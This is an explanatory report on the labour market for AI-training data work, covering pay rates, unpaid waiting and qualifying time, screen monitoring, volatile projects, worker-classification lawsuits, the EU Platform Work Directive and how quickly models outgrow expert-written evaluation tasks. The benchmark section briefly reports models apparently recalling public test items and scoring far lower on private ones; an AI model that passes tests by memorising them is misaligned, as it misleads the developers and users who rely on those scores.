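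The chapter on annotators doesn't report what they earned, but the study's other estimates allow a rough calculation. Oxford Economics estimates that the American market was worth about $3.8 billion in 2024 and that more than 200,000 people earned money from it. If vendors paid out two thirds of that revenue, as Mercor does, the average would be about $12,700 a year, or $240 a week. Both estimates are loose, because Oxford Economics derived the market size from commercial research reports and company accounts and scaled up the headcount from Scale AI's data. Still, the result suggests that the work was a sideline for most of the people doing it in 2024.

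### Unpaid hours

Contractors can also spend many unpaid hours taking qualifying tests, reading long instructions, redoing rejected tasks or waiting for new ones. A flat fee adds another risk, because the vendor decides how long a task should take and the contractor isn't paid for any extra time.

Suppose that a lawyer signs up to write ten lease tasks at $300 each. The vendor expects a task to take three hours and advertises the job at $100 an hour. The unpaid time might add up like this:

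| What happens | Total pay | Total hours | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as advertised | $3,000 | 30 | $100 |
| Each task takes four hours instead of three | $3,000 | 40 | $75 |
| The vendor rejects one task and doesn't pay for it | $2,700 | 40 | $67.50 |
| Interview, test and instructions take five unpaid hours | $2,700 | 45 | $60 |
| The lawyer spends three hours waiting for tasks | $2,700 | 48 | $56.25 |

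The lawyer ends up with a little over half the advertised rate. If the project lasts four weeks and the next one starts two weeks later, the lawyer's income averages $450 a week.

These numbers are invented, and not every contractor would lose so much. Some vendors pay for trials. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon cites a Mercor freelancer who received $300 for an onboarding task after the company approved it. A flat fee can also favour the contractor when a task takes less time than expected. Experts who solved APEX-Agents tasks from scratch took about a fifth less time than the task writers had estimated.

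Idle time can hurt workers more than any of this. The copywriter in 凤凰网's account saw an advertisement promising at least $45 an hour. She was interviewed by an AI system, waited several weeks for an offer, signed a contract and agreed to put monitoring software on her computer. The project paused after two days and never restarted. If she worked eight hours on each of those days at $45 an hour, she earned $720, or $180 a week over a month that included the wait. She had been counting on the job to pay the rent due up front on a new flat. A salary would remove this risk. Z Finance reports that Handshake AI now employs about 800 experts full time, but they are a tiny part of the workforce.

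The best figures on unpaid time come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, 160 American data workers filled it in, and 15 of them gave interviews. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received any pay for this time. More than half went unpaid while taking tests to qualify for work. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors but only 10% of full-time employees.

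The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week and $22,620 a year. Eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut the effective rate to $11.76 an hour. Of the 22 people who had worked out their effective rate, 16 thought they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage.

Time limits can reduce pay just as much. A former Outlier worker described a project that gave people two hours to make a model produce a bad answer and paid them nothing if they failed, however close they had come. A rater at Telus, a vendor that works for Google, said that raters were paid for five minutes to review a video even if watching it properly took ten. A rater who takes the full ten minutes earns half the stated rate, and can earn the full rate only by rushing.

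AWU-CWA and TechEquity circulated the survey through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The organisers also campaign for better conditions. Most respondents worked in ordinary rating and labelling, so the results can't be applied directly to lawyers on $150 an hour. But practices such as unpaid qualifying time could affect both groups. Someone who spends five unpaid hours qualifying for a ten-hour project earns a third less per hour than the stated rate, whatever that rate is.

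### What contracts and job profiles add

Deel's data come from signed contracts, which makes them a useful check on advertised pay. By the end of 2025, more than 70,000 AI trainers worked through the platform's customers, 58% of them in the United States. About 30% earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and only 6% earned $100 or more. Press coverage often starts from that top group. For example, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes recruitment at $100 an hour or more.

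Several things could explain why pay is lower in Deel's contracts than on the job board. Vendors need to advertise for specialists, but can fill a generalist project from people who have already signed up. A $200 listing also counts once on the job board, whether it leads to one hire or a hundred. Deel's figures cover a slightly earlier period and include only workers whose employers use its software. Neither advertised nor contracted rates account for idle weeks and unpaid hours.

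Data annotators came fourth in LinkedIn's ranking of the fastest-growing American jobs for 2026, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *If you want a new job in 2026*. LinkedIn based the list on jobs that its members started between January 2023 and July 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US* reports. Someone who added the title to their profile after two days on a cancelled project would presumably count as much as someone in a permanent post, so the ranking may be weaker evidence of a boom than it is sometimes taken to be.

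The ranking also doesn't separate experts from generalists. According to Briefly's *LinkedIn's Rising Jobs Report Shows the Promise-and Limits-of AI*, LinkedIn describes data annotators as people who label and review training data, often after careers in editing, content or research. That description fits both a former magazine editor writing rubrics and one rating chatbot replies for $15 an hour. The ranking is good evidence that many more Americans tried this work, but it doesn't show how much they earned or how long they stayed. The period it covers also ended just before some of the best-known dismissals of generalists.

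### Generalists lose work and pay

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed around 500 data annotation workers, as New Stardom's *Understanding Remote AI and Data Annotation Jobs* notes. Business Insider, which broke the story, reported that the company was cutting generalist tutors and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. This is the clearest public case of a developer replacing one group with the other, because xAI announced both decisions together. However, the expansion was only a plan, and xAI's tutors were a small share of annotators worldwide.

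Google's contractors had a similar year. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products. GlobalLogic paid the raters it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some of the workers had been campaigning over pay and job security, so a fall in demand isn't the only possible reason for the dismissals. One rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, before the cuts, the person in charge of Google's rating projects had warned them to work faster or lose the project.

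Mercor's generalists have also seen lower rates. When the company ended its project on Meta's short videos in November 2025, contractors said it offered them a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of 24%. Mercor disputed the coverage. Still, the rates are hard to reconcile with the company's high average. If 5,000 of its 30,000 contractors earned $21 an hour and the overall average was $95, the other 25,000 would have averaged about $110. That is possible, but large generalist projects may instead count for little in the average.

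American generalists earn about $12 to $21 an hour, according to several sources that collected their figures separately. HireArt's range for entry-level workers is $12.50 to $15.50, the union survey's median is $15, and Deel's largest reported group earns $15 to $20. In the union survey, a Telus rater in Missouri reported earning $14 an hour, 25 cents above the state's minimum wage at the time. By contrast, EconoTimes reports that a radiologist made about as much in one hour of data work as an experienced generalist made in a week.

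India supplies 7.2% of the AI trainers on Deel, the Philippines 4.6% and Kenya 1.7%. Cunningham gives $15 an hour as an example of what an annotator in the Philippines can earn. Singapore and New Zealand have the highest median pay in the Asia-Pacific region, at $25.20, according to Tech Edition's *AI trainers emerge as fastest growing cross border role in global hiring*.

These are probably among the better jobs. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, interviewed data workers and found that most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones and self-driving cars. They normally made as little as A$6 (about US$4) a day, or even less. Specialists with doctorates in richer countries could get A$400 to A$800 an hour, but such tasks were rare. Eight hours at Deel's $15 would bring in $120, or 30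 times the US$4 for a day of general tasks. Deel's data cover people a company has hired under contract, whereas many data workers pick up small jobs from a platform without such a contract.

Many of these workers are also unpaid for a large part of their working time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week and received no pay for 7.8 of them (34%). The figure is several years old and covers platform work in general.

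Kenya has lost two of its best-known sources of annotation work. Scale AI shut its Remotasks platform there in March 2024, as Rest of World reported, and Sama is selling off its assets. Other firms may have taken on the work, so Kenyans may not be doing less annotation overall. But people who had relied on one employer or platform had to start again with another.

### Has the work shrunk, moved or changed its name?

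The evidence of shrinkage is strongest at particular companies. In early 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, an Australian firm that had supplied many of its raters. Appen's annual revenue fell from about $447 million in 2021 to about $234 million in 2024. These figures are more reliable than most in this field because Appen is a listed company with audited accounts. But they don't separate a fall in demand from customers moving to rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI, both of which were growing quickly in the same years.

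Some work has moved to new suppliers and new kinds of data. New Stardom reports that Uber started a data-labelling business in 2024, with contractors in India, the United States, Canada, Poland and Nicaragua, and that Finnish prisons train inmates to label data. People without professional training can still find work. In *Record Videos at Home for AI*, a December 2026 listing on AITraining.jobs, the vendor Mindrift offers $70 to anyone in 18 countries who can film a set of short videos with an iPhone and a television. That is $35 an hour if filming takes two hours and $14 if it takes five.

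Relabelling is harder to measure, but examples exist. Deel's "AI trainers" include generalists as well as physicists and doctors. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited biologists as experts, then given them the same tasks and pay as everyone else. Google, by contrast, began encouraging raters in late 2024 to rate the parts they understood of material that needed expertise they lacked. It had previously told them to skip such material. In the Chinese order that Z Finance traced, the buyer paid for specialist data but got commodity annotation by students.

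The Outlier survey is consistent with this. Of the annotators who responded, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and about four in ten had a master's or doctorate. But they most commonly worked on language, creative writing and generalist projects, and only 3% contributed mainly to projects that involved writing rubrics. Many well-educated people evidently do work that doesn't depend on their degrees, so a vendor's count of its contractors' qualifications is a poor guide to how much expert work it sells.

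Generalist work seems to have become less well paid and less secure at several large buyers, though some of it has continued under other names and with other suppliers. It is unclear whether the total amount of generalist work has fallen. LinkedIn counts people who start jobs, Deel counts contracts, and job boards count advertisements, but none of them counts paid hours. Mercor reports total daily payouts but does not divide them between doctors and generalists. A vendor's payroll records could settle much of this, because they show what each contractor worked on, for how long and at what rate.

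## How is the work organised, and who bears the risk?

Mercor tracks some contractors' working time to the second but doesn't promise them any work. The fullest account of these conditions is *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for New York magazine and The Verge. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They weren't a random sample, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

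### From the interview to the cancellation

Katya, the copywriter whose story 凤凰网 also told, found Mercor through a LinkedIn post by another firm, Crossing Hurdles. Some vendors recruit through universities. Nieman Lab describes a journalism graduate with no experience of data work whom Outlier approached through Handshake, her university's recruiting portal.

Applicants to Mercor talk to an AI interviewer. The interview takes 20 minutes, and one is enough for roles across the platform, according to Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*. Katya's interviewer, a voice called Melvin, asked specific questions about her CV. Automated interviews cost so little that a vendor has no reason to limit them. Doing well in one doesn't guarantee work. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says isn't unusual.

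Mercor's offer required a background check and monitoring software. Katya then joined a group chat where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours, and other contractors reviewed the results. Nobody told her which developer the work was for. She thought the pay was very good and enjoyed the two days of work she got before Mercor paused and then cancelled the project.

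Katya's next project, rating chatbot conversations, came in short bursts. A manager would announce that tasks would arrive in half an hour, and everyone would rush to do as many as possible before they ran out. A third project was much like the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to write prompts that made the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed about Mercor also described demands rising as pay and time limits fell. New recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up.

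The monitoring program, Insightful, records what contractors do on their computers and, after a few minutes without typing, shows a message asking whether they are working. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI, since customers are paying for human expertise.

Tight time limits can defeat both purposes. Chris, a television producer, turned Insightful off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he went over the target time. A retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned the program off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human. In cases like these, the vendor's records show an expert working quickly and honestly,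 but the developer may be getting a chatbot's ideas.

Workers on Surge's platform can lose their place without being told. They log in and find no tasks listed, which happens often enough that they call it "the dash of death". One man who had helped train voice models found that the support button had also stopped working.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that projects can grow, pause or end at any time as customers' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Mercor also defended replacing the $21-an-hour project for Meta with one that paid $16. AI Productivity reports that the company promised steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. A contractor would have to work 31% more hours at the new rate to earn the same.

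Some people do well from this work. Dzieza spoke to a playwright making $10,000 a month and a chemist who also found jobs demonstrating poker and singing. People who joined Mercor early said they had liked the better pay and having human supervisors to ask, where other platforms relied on algorithms. Others have mixed feelings. Katie Williams, a video editor who had worked for Mercor for six months, joked with friends about training AI to take her job, according to Wall Street Journal interviews cited by Futurism.

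Hagberg's explanation fits some workers better than others. Some, according to Bianet, do this work in the evenings on top of a full-time job, so a pause costs them some extra income, but Katya was relying on the money for rent. The work was also not always flexible enough for contractors to choose tasks as their time and interest allowed, as the guide advises. Several of the professionals Dzieza interviewed complained of compulsory video meetings and long hours, and a lawyer said people felt they had to be available at any time of day.

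### Why the work comes in bursts

Much of the disruption comes from how developers train models. People across the industry described a pattern to Dzieza in which a developer discovers that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and asks a vendor for data. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have finished a batch. The project then pauses while the developer finds out how the batch affects the model.

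After that, the developer may want slightly different tasks. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original quote is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or asks people to work faster. The developer might also decide it has enough data, switch to another vendor or ask for organic chemists only. Training probably also makes the next batch harder to write, because a model that has learned from the first batch passes more tasks of the same kind. That would help explain why Katya's third project demanded more than her first.

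Vendors often get little warning themselves. A senior employee of a large vendor told Dzieza that developers tell vendors little, sometimes because they don't yet know what they need and sometimes because they are comparing prices. The vendor may train a thousand people for a contract that then falls through.

Only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A vendor that can't staff such a contract quickly may lose it, so it helps to have far more contractors available than it needs. This surplus costs almost nothing, because the vendor doesn't pay contractors while they wait. The surplus also leads contractors to grab tasks before somebody else does.

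### Who pays for idle time

Suppose a lawyer keeps 40 hours a week free for a six-week project. Tasks about leases arrive for three weeks, and the developer then spends three weeks testing the batch. The vendor expected each task to take three hours, but each takes four, so the lawyer finishes 30 tasks.

| Arrangement | Lawyer's income | Vendor's cost per task | Who pays for the idle weeks | Who pays for the slow tasks |
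|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly contract at $100 | $12,000 | $400 | Lawyer | Vendor |
| Piece rate of $300 | $9,000 | $300 | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| Employment at $100 an hour | $24,000 | $800 | Vendor | Vendor |

A strict time limit can turn hourly pay into a piece rate. If the lawyer, like Chris, works the fourth hour of each task off the clock, the vendor pays for only 90 hours and the lawyer earns $9,000.

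Employing the lawyer at $50 an hour for all six weeks would cost the vendor $12,000, or $400 a task, the same as under the hourly contract, leaving aside payroll taxes and benefits. Half of the contractor's $100 an hour therefore makes up for the weeks without work. The contractor can fill those weeks with other jobs, but only if another vendor or client needs a lawyer then.

A large vendor can usually cope with idle time better than one person can, because its projects don't all pause at the same time. But it can't easily move an idle lawyer to a chemistry project, so employment makes the most sense in fields with steady demand.

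Handshake seems to have found enough steady demand to employ some experts. The senior employee told Dzieza that every vendor avoids making promises to workers, but Z Finance reports that Handshake has about 800 experts on full-time contracts. If each earned $125,000 a year, HireArt's estimate for a subject expert, their salaries would total $100 million a year, about a seventh of what Handshake was paying experts at its April 2026 rate. Although the salary is an assumption, the total suggests that a large vendor can afford to bear the risk for part of its workforce.

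### One payment for a reusable product

A contractor normally gets one payment for a task, however many models later train on it. Under US copyright law, an employer automatically owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, but contractors own their work unless they sign it away, so a vendor needs a signed transfer of rights from each contractor.

Vendors could instead use a "work made for hire" agreement, which makes the customer the legal author from the start. The law allows this for only nine kinds of commissioned work, including tests and "answer material for a test", which might describe a rubric. But California treats anyone who commissions work on these terms as an employer for workers' compensation and unemployment insurance, so vendors there have good reason to use an ordinary transfer of rights.

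The argument for continuing payments, or residuals, is that the fee doesn't reflect the value of reuse. If a vendor sells a $1,000 task to four developers, for example, the experts' $670 is only 17% of the revenue. Screenwriters receive residuals when a studio reuses their work, and some now write training data. One told Dzieza she heard about Mercor in a Facebook group for Writers Guild of America members. A continuing payment would also give the lawyer a reason to update a lease rubric when the law changes.

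One difficulty with paying task writers royalties is measuring what a single task contributes. In Surge AI's customer support study, the 1,000 training tasks raised the pass rate by an average of about a hundredth of a percentage point each, while passing one more test task would have raised it by two thirds of a point. Nobody could have worked out a fair royalty for any one writer from those results.

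Paying royalties for later use also exposes the expert to more risk. Somebody who needs rent money may prefer $670 now to $500 and a share of future sales, especially if the task could become too easy for models within a year. A developer could avoid the royalty by having a model reword the rubric, because copyright protects the wording but not the knowledge behind it.

A share of resales would be more practical, since the vendor knows how many times it has sold a task. An extra 10% of each sale after the first would give the experts in the example another $300. But this might not add much to contractors' income for now, because Mercor's payout of two thirds suggests resales are still a small part of its business.

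The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested to Dzieza that workers may need organisations like unions that own data collectively and stop buyers from playing people off against one another. Such a body could negotiate a payment per task or per training run and divide the money by a simple rule, without measuring each rubric's effect. But US labour law guarantees employees, not contractors, the right to bargain collectively, and contractors who agree on prices among themselves may be breaking antitrust law.

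### Two sets of secrets

Secrecy also weakens contractors' bargaining position. Managers refer to a project by a codename and to the customer as "the client". Contractors who discover the client's identity may not tell anyone, even colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provided expertise in a certain field to improve models for a leading AI lab. Some contractors are so worried about breaking the rules that they use nicknames for the codenames, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

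The company's guide recommends keeping a résumé or portfolio of past projects to get better-paid work, but contractors are allowed to put very little in one. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps AI developers keep pay down, because contractors can't charge for experience they can't prove. Developers also have a more legitimate reason for secrecy, to keep their training plans from rivals.

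Contractors also have duties to past employers and clients. The conflict is clearest when a vendor asks for real files. Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI had done this. Removing names may not be enough, because a deal's size and date can identify the companies involved. The company that receives the files can also be at risk, because US trade secret law can apply if it has reason to know the information was disclosed improperly.

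A vendor can avoid using real files by having professionals invent a project and its documents, as Mercor did for APEX-Agents. This takes a lot of expert time, and one worker told Dzieza about working several 16-hour days.

Even if experts use no files from past work, they have to separate general skill from what they learned in confidence. A lawyer writing a rubric can use their knowledge of how notice clauses work, but their duty of confidentiality bars them from including a former client's secret fallback position. A reviewer who doesn't know where a criterion came from is unlikely to notice the breach.

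Conflicts of interest are hard to check when workers know the client only by a codename. For example, a lawyer whose firm represents publishers suing an AI developer might want to avoid training that developer's models, but can't find out whether it is the client. If workers use the same computer for another job, software that records everything they do may also capture that employer's documents.

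### The suits against vendors

Idle time costs the vendors little because they treat the workers as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, paid breaks, sick pay or unemployment benefits. Several lawsuits challenge this classification.

Two former workers sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and the law firm Clarkson brought a similar case against Surge AI there in May 2025. By March 2026, according to Dzieza, Scale was settling, and workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. The plaintiffs allege that the companies exert "extraordinary control" over people they call independent. One of the Mercor suits, filed in December 2025, alleges that a man accepted a project without knowing it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he then risked losing access to the platform if he withdrew. A settlement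 wouldn't decide whether the workers were employees.

California's ABC test is unusually favourable to workers. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves all three of these points:

- The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work.

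The second point looks hard for a data vendor to prove, because its business is selling the tasks its contractors write. It could argue that it only introduces experts to AI developers, and Mercor describes itself as a marketplace that connects the two, but marketplaces don't usually set time limits or decide which rubrics to reject. On the third point, a lawyer with their own practice has an independent business, but that business advises clients and doesn't write rubrics.

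California exempts licensed lawyers, accountants and engineers from the ABC test when they are practising their profession, and applies a more flexible test instead. It is debatable whether a lawyer who writes a rubric for an invented lease is practising law. If the exemption applied, the lawyer could have weaker protection than a generalist rater.

California employees who aren't exempt from overtime earn one and a half times their normal rate after eight hours in a day and double after twelve. For five 16-hour days at $100 an hour, such an employee would earn $11,000 and a contractor $8,000. An employer could often avoid paying overtime by putting professionals on a salary, but it would then also have to pay them for slow weeks.

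For generalists, the minimum wage matters more. Mercor's replacement project paid $16 an hour, 50 cents below California's minimum at the time. Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Paying them less than the state minimum would be illegal if they were employees.

Disputes over whether a worker is an independent contractor can take years to settle. Drivers first brought such cases against Uber more than a decade ago, and in July 2026 a jury still had to decide one driver's status, with the burden of proof on the company (Human Resources Director, *Uber can't dodge lawsuit by calling driver an independent contractor*, 2026). Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, thinks data workers are in some ways worse off than drivers, because Uber needs drivers in a particular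 city, where they can organise and press for regulation, while a data vendor can recruit elsewhere.

### The US federal rule

Federal wage law uses a different test, which the government has just reinterpreted. The U.S. Department of Labor announced a rule to replace its 2024 one in *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026). The new rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, which leaves time for opponents to challenge it first, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

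The 2024 rule formally remains in effect until then, but in May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop applying the rule's analysis, according to Hugo Lawyer's *Independent Contractor vs. Employee Under the 2026 DOL Rule*. The department also closed an investigation into Scale AI's compliance with wage law that month, TechCrunch reported.

Both versions of the Labor Department's rule classify workers by whether they depend on a company for work or are in business for themselves. The 2024 rule weighs six main factors without ranking them. J News Network's *Labor Department finalizes rule restoring streamlined test* (2026) explains that the new rule gives more weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. If both factors point to the same classification, it is probably right. Actual practice also counts for more than what the contract allows.

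Contractors can turn down projects and work for several vendors, which suggests independence, but the vendor sets the time limits, watches their screens and removes people who are slow. Vendors can point out that the 2021 rule, which the new one closely resembles, didn't count ordinary deadlines and quality standards as control, though second-by-second monitoring is harder to describe as an ordinary quality standard.

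The other main factor favours classing the workers as employees. According to the law firm Michael Best, whose analysis is summarised in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), independent contractors make business decisions that affect their profits, such as buying equipment or hiring helpers, whereas employees can generally earn more only by working longer or faster. Somebody writing rubrics is in the employee's position, whether paid by the hour or by the piece. Michael Best also notes that income from elsewhere doesn't settle the matter, so a doctor who writes rubrics in the evenings isn't automatically a contractor.

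The lesser factors point in different directions. Rubric writing takes a lot of skill and the projects are short, which suggests a contractor. But the writer's work is one step in a process that includes reviewers and graders, which suggests an employee. The new rule is widely seen as friendlier to business, but it doesn't guarantee that vendors would win a dispute over classification. It also doesn't change state law, so California's test still applies there. Michael Best expects federal rules to keep shifting back and forth as administrations change.

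### The European Union's directive

In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. When the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption needn't apply in tax, criminal or social security cases.

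The directive almost certainly covers much of this work. It applies to companies that organise paid work for customers at least partly online and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, and the company can be based outside the EU as long as the worker is in the EU. A vendor that assigns rubrics and tracks contractors with software fits this description well, but a job board that only publishes advertisements doesn't.

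Being covered doesn't make somebody an employee. The European Commission proposed five signs of control, any two of which would trigger the presumption of employment, but the final text leaves the definition to national law and practice, with EU case law taken into account. In a 2020 case about a parcel courier, the EU's Court of Justice indicated that someone free to refuse jobs, use a substitute and work for competitors is generally self-employed, provided the independence is real. Contractors can usually refuse jobs and work for competitors, but a vendor that interviews and vets each expert is unlikely to accept a substitute.

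Some countries acted before the deadline. Portugal and Belgium introduced presumptions of employment for platform workers in 2023, and Croatia followed in 2024. Spain's 2021 law covers only delivery riders, so it would not help someone writing rubrics. If a country's law falls short of the directive, a contractor there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

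Several of the directive's protections also apply to the self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. The man whose Surge tasks disappeared received no message or explanation. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately. When Mercor moved thousands of people to its $16 project, it switched off direct messages between them.

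## Does the work last once the evaluations are written?

Stronger rights for contractors help only while somebody wants to buy their work. A developer keeps the tasks it has paid for, so its collection can stay large, or even grow, while it commissions fewer new ones. The expert hours needed in a year are

hours = h × (d + g) × S

S is the number of tasks in use, d is the share that developers retire and replace each year, g is the growth in coverage as a share of S, and h is the number of expert hours each new task takes. The figures below are illustrative, since developers don't publish the real ones.

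| | S | d | g | h | Expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection still growing | 100,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.8 million |
| Growth stops | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 million |
| Growth stops and models halve the hours per task | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 million |
| Growth stops a year later | 200,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 1.6 million |

If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, employment falls from 1,000 people in the first row to about 220 in the third, although developers are using as many tasks as before. The economist John Maurice Clark described this pattern in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917). Orders for new railway cars depended on how fast traffic was growing, so they could fall while traffic was still rising. The outlook is better in the last row because a bigger collection of tasks needs more replacements.

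The real market is larger than the example. Mercor alone paid its contractors about $409 million in the first half of 2026. That would buy 4.3 million hours of work at its advertised average of $95 an hour, or 8.2 million at $50. Some of that time went on ratings and other work.

### How quickly tasks wear out

Developers may drop a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. Models now approach that level within months, even on tests built by professionals. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, Mercor's leaderboards and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last of these measures how often an AI agent does a real freelance project at least as well as a person did.

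| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 23.3% | 80.3% | Eight months |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 24.0% | 82.4% | Under a year |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 2.5% | 15.8% | Under eight months |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% on APEX-Agents when Mercor tested it in mid-2026. By autumn, Mercor reported a score of 75.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, behind the top-ranked model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mercor revised the test in September, so the early and late scores aren't strictly comparable.

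These averages allow a rough estimate of d. For Gemini 4 Argon to average 82.4%, at least 41% of the tasks must have a pass rate above 70%. If the model passes most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, the share is closer to 82%. A developer that bought similar tasks in January might therefore have retired between two fifths and four fifths of them by autumn, so a d of 0.8 is plausible but towards the top of the range. If tasks typically lasted eight months, d would be 1.5.

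Even the people who sell such tasks have underestimated how quickly models improve at them. In February 2026, Foody expected models to pass about half of the consulting tasks by the end of the year, according to Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* shows that GPT-6 Astra had reached 67.3% by September, although the best score in investment banking was 55.7%.

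GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations, has also become much easier for models. The starting point was GPT-4o, which matched or beat a professional on 13.7% of tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. On a more recent leaderboard from Mercor, five models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but only 58% to 65% on new tasks that Mercor had kept private. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. Some models may have learned the public tasks, or the private tasks may just be harder. Mercor sells private tasks, so it benefits from a large gap between the public and private scores.

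Developers also retire tests that turn out to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on that test, a set of 500 software problems. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that was not in the instructions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also recall the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

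OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Both tests drew their tasks from existing records of software projects, which is cheaper than commissioning experts. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests specifically for models, which would create more expert work. The audits also needed experts, with five engineers reviewing each of 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

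### Longer tasks take longer to write

As models improve, experts have to work harder to find tasks the models can't do. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected demand to move towards long jobs that span several applications. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes expert task-writing as a new cost centre and reports that the length of task leading models can complete with 50% success doubles roughly every seven months. If writing time grew at the same rate, a task that takes ten hours to write now would take about 33 hours a year later. Even with no growth in coverage, replacing 80% of 100,000 tasks each year would then take about 2.6 million hours a year.

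Writing time may not rise that fast, because a task that takes a model all day doesn't necessarily take ten times as long to write as one that takes an hour. But checking also gets harder, and Lambert argues that past a certain difficulty, checking the answer key is the main bottleneck. Lambert's example comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from academics. The official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 is oganesson, but chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, and it exists only when a laboratory makes it.

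Model-drafted rubrics, by contrast, lower h. FinProBench estimates that they cut drafting time from four hours to 35 minutes. A proportional cut would reduce a 33-hour task to just under five hours, about half the original ten. Vendors' time limits can also make h look smaller than it is, because some contractors work past them unpaid or turn to a chatbot.

### How much work is left to cover

Mercor's map of the American economy gives one indication of how much evaluation work remains. A task counts as covered if public tests and Mercor's own include at least five questions on it, and only 924 of 18,797 occupational tasks meet that threshold. Bringing the rest up to five would take about 89,000 new questions, or roughly 890,000 hours at ten hours each. Mercor's contractors probably worked more hours than that in two months of early 2026.

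Training needs far more material than measurement does. Writing 1,000 tasks for each of the 923 occupations would take about 9.2 million hours, roughly a year's work for Mercor's contractors at the slower of the two estimates. Covering every occupation once is therefore a large but finite project. After that, employment would depend on the need to replace retired tasks, write longer ones and account for differences between employers.

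Those differences could be a much bigger source of work. Riley quotes Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's co-chief executive, as saying that a model can do well on a public test and still fail on a particular firm's systems, policies and unusual cases. If 2,000 large companies each bought 100 tasks to compare models, experts would need two million hours to write them. If each bought 1,000 tasks for training, experts would need 20 million hours. The smaller figure is more realistic, because few companies do enough of any one job to recover the cost of a training set.

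Garrett Lord of Handshake sees most of the room for growth in fields such as oil and gas, retail and manufacturing. According to 虎嗅网, he says these fields have no equivalent of GitHub, where programmers have left a detailed public record of their work. To train a model as a petroleum engineer, Handshake has to find out which files and software an engineer uses and where judgement matters, then recreate all of it. Lord says AI developers have committed tens of billions of dollars to professional fields like these, several times Depue's estimate of the whole industry's yearly spending on outside data.

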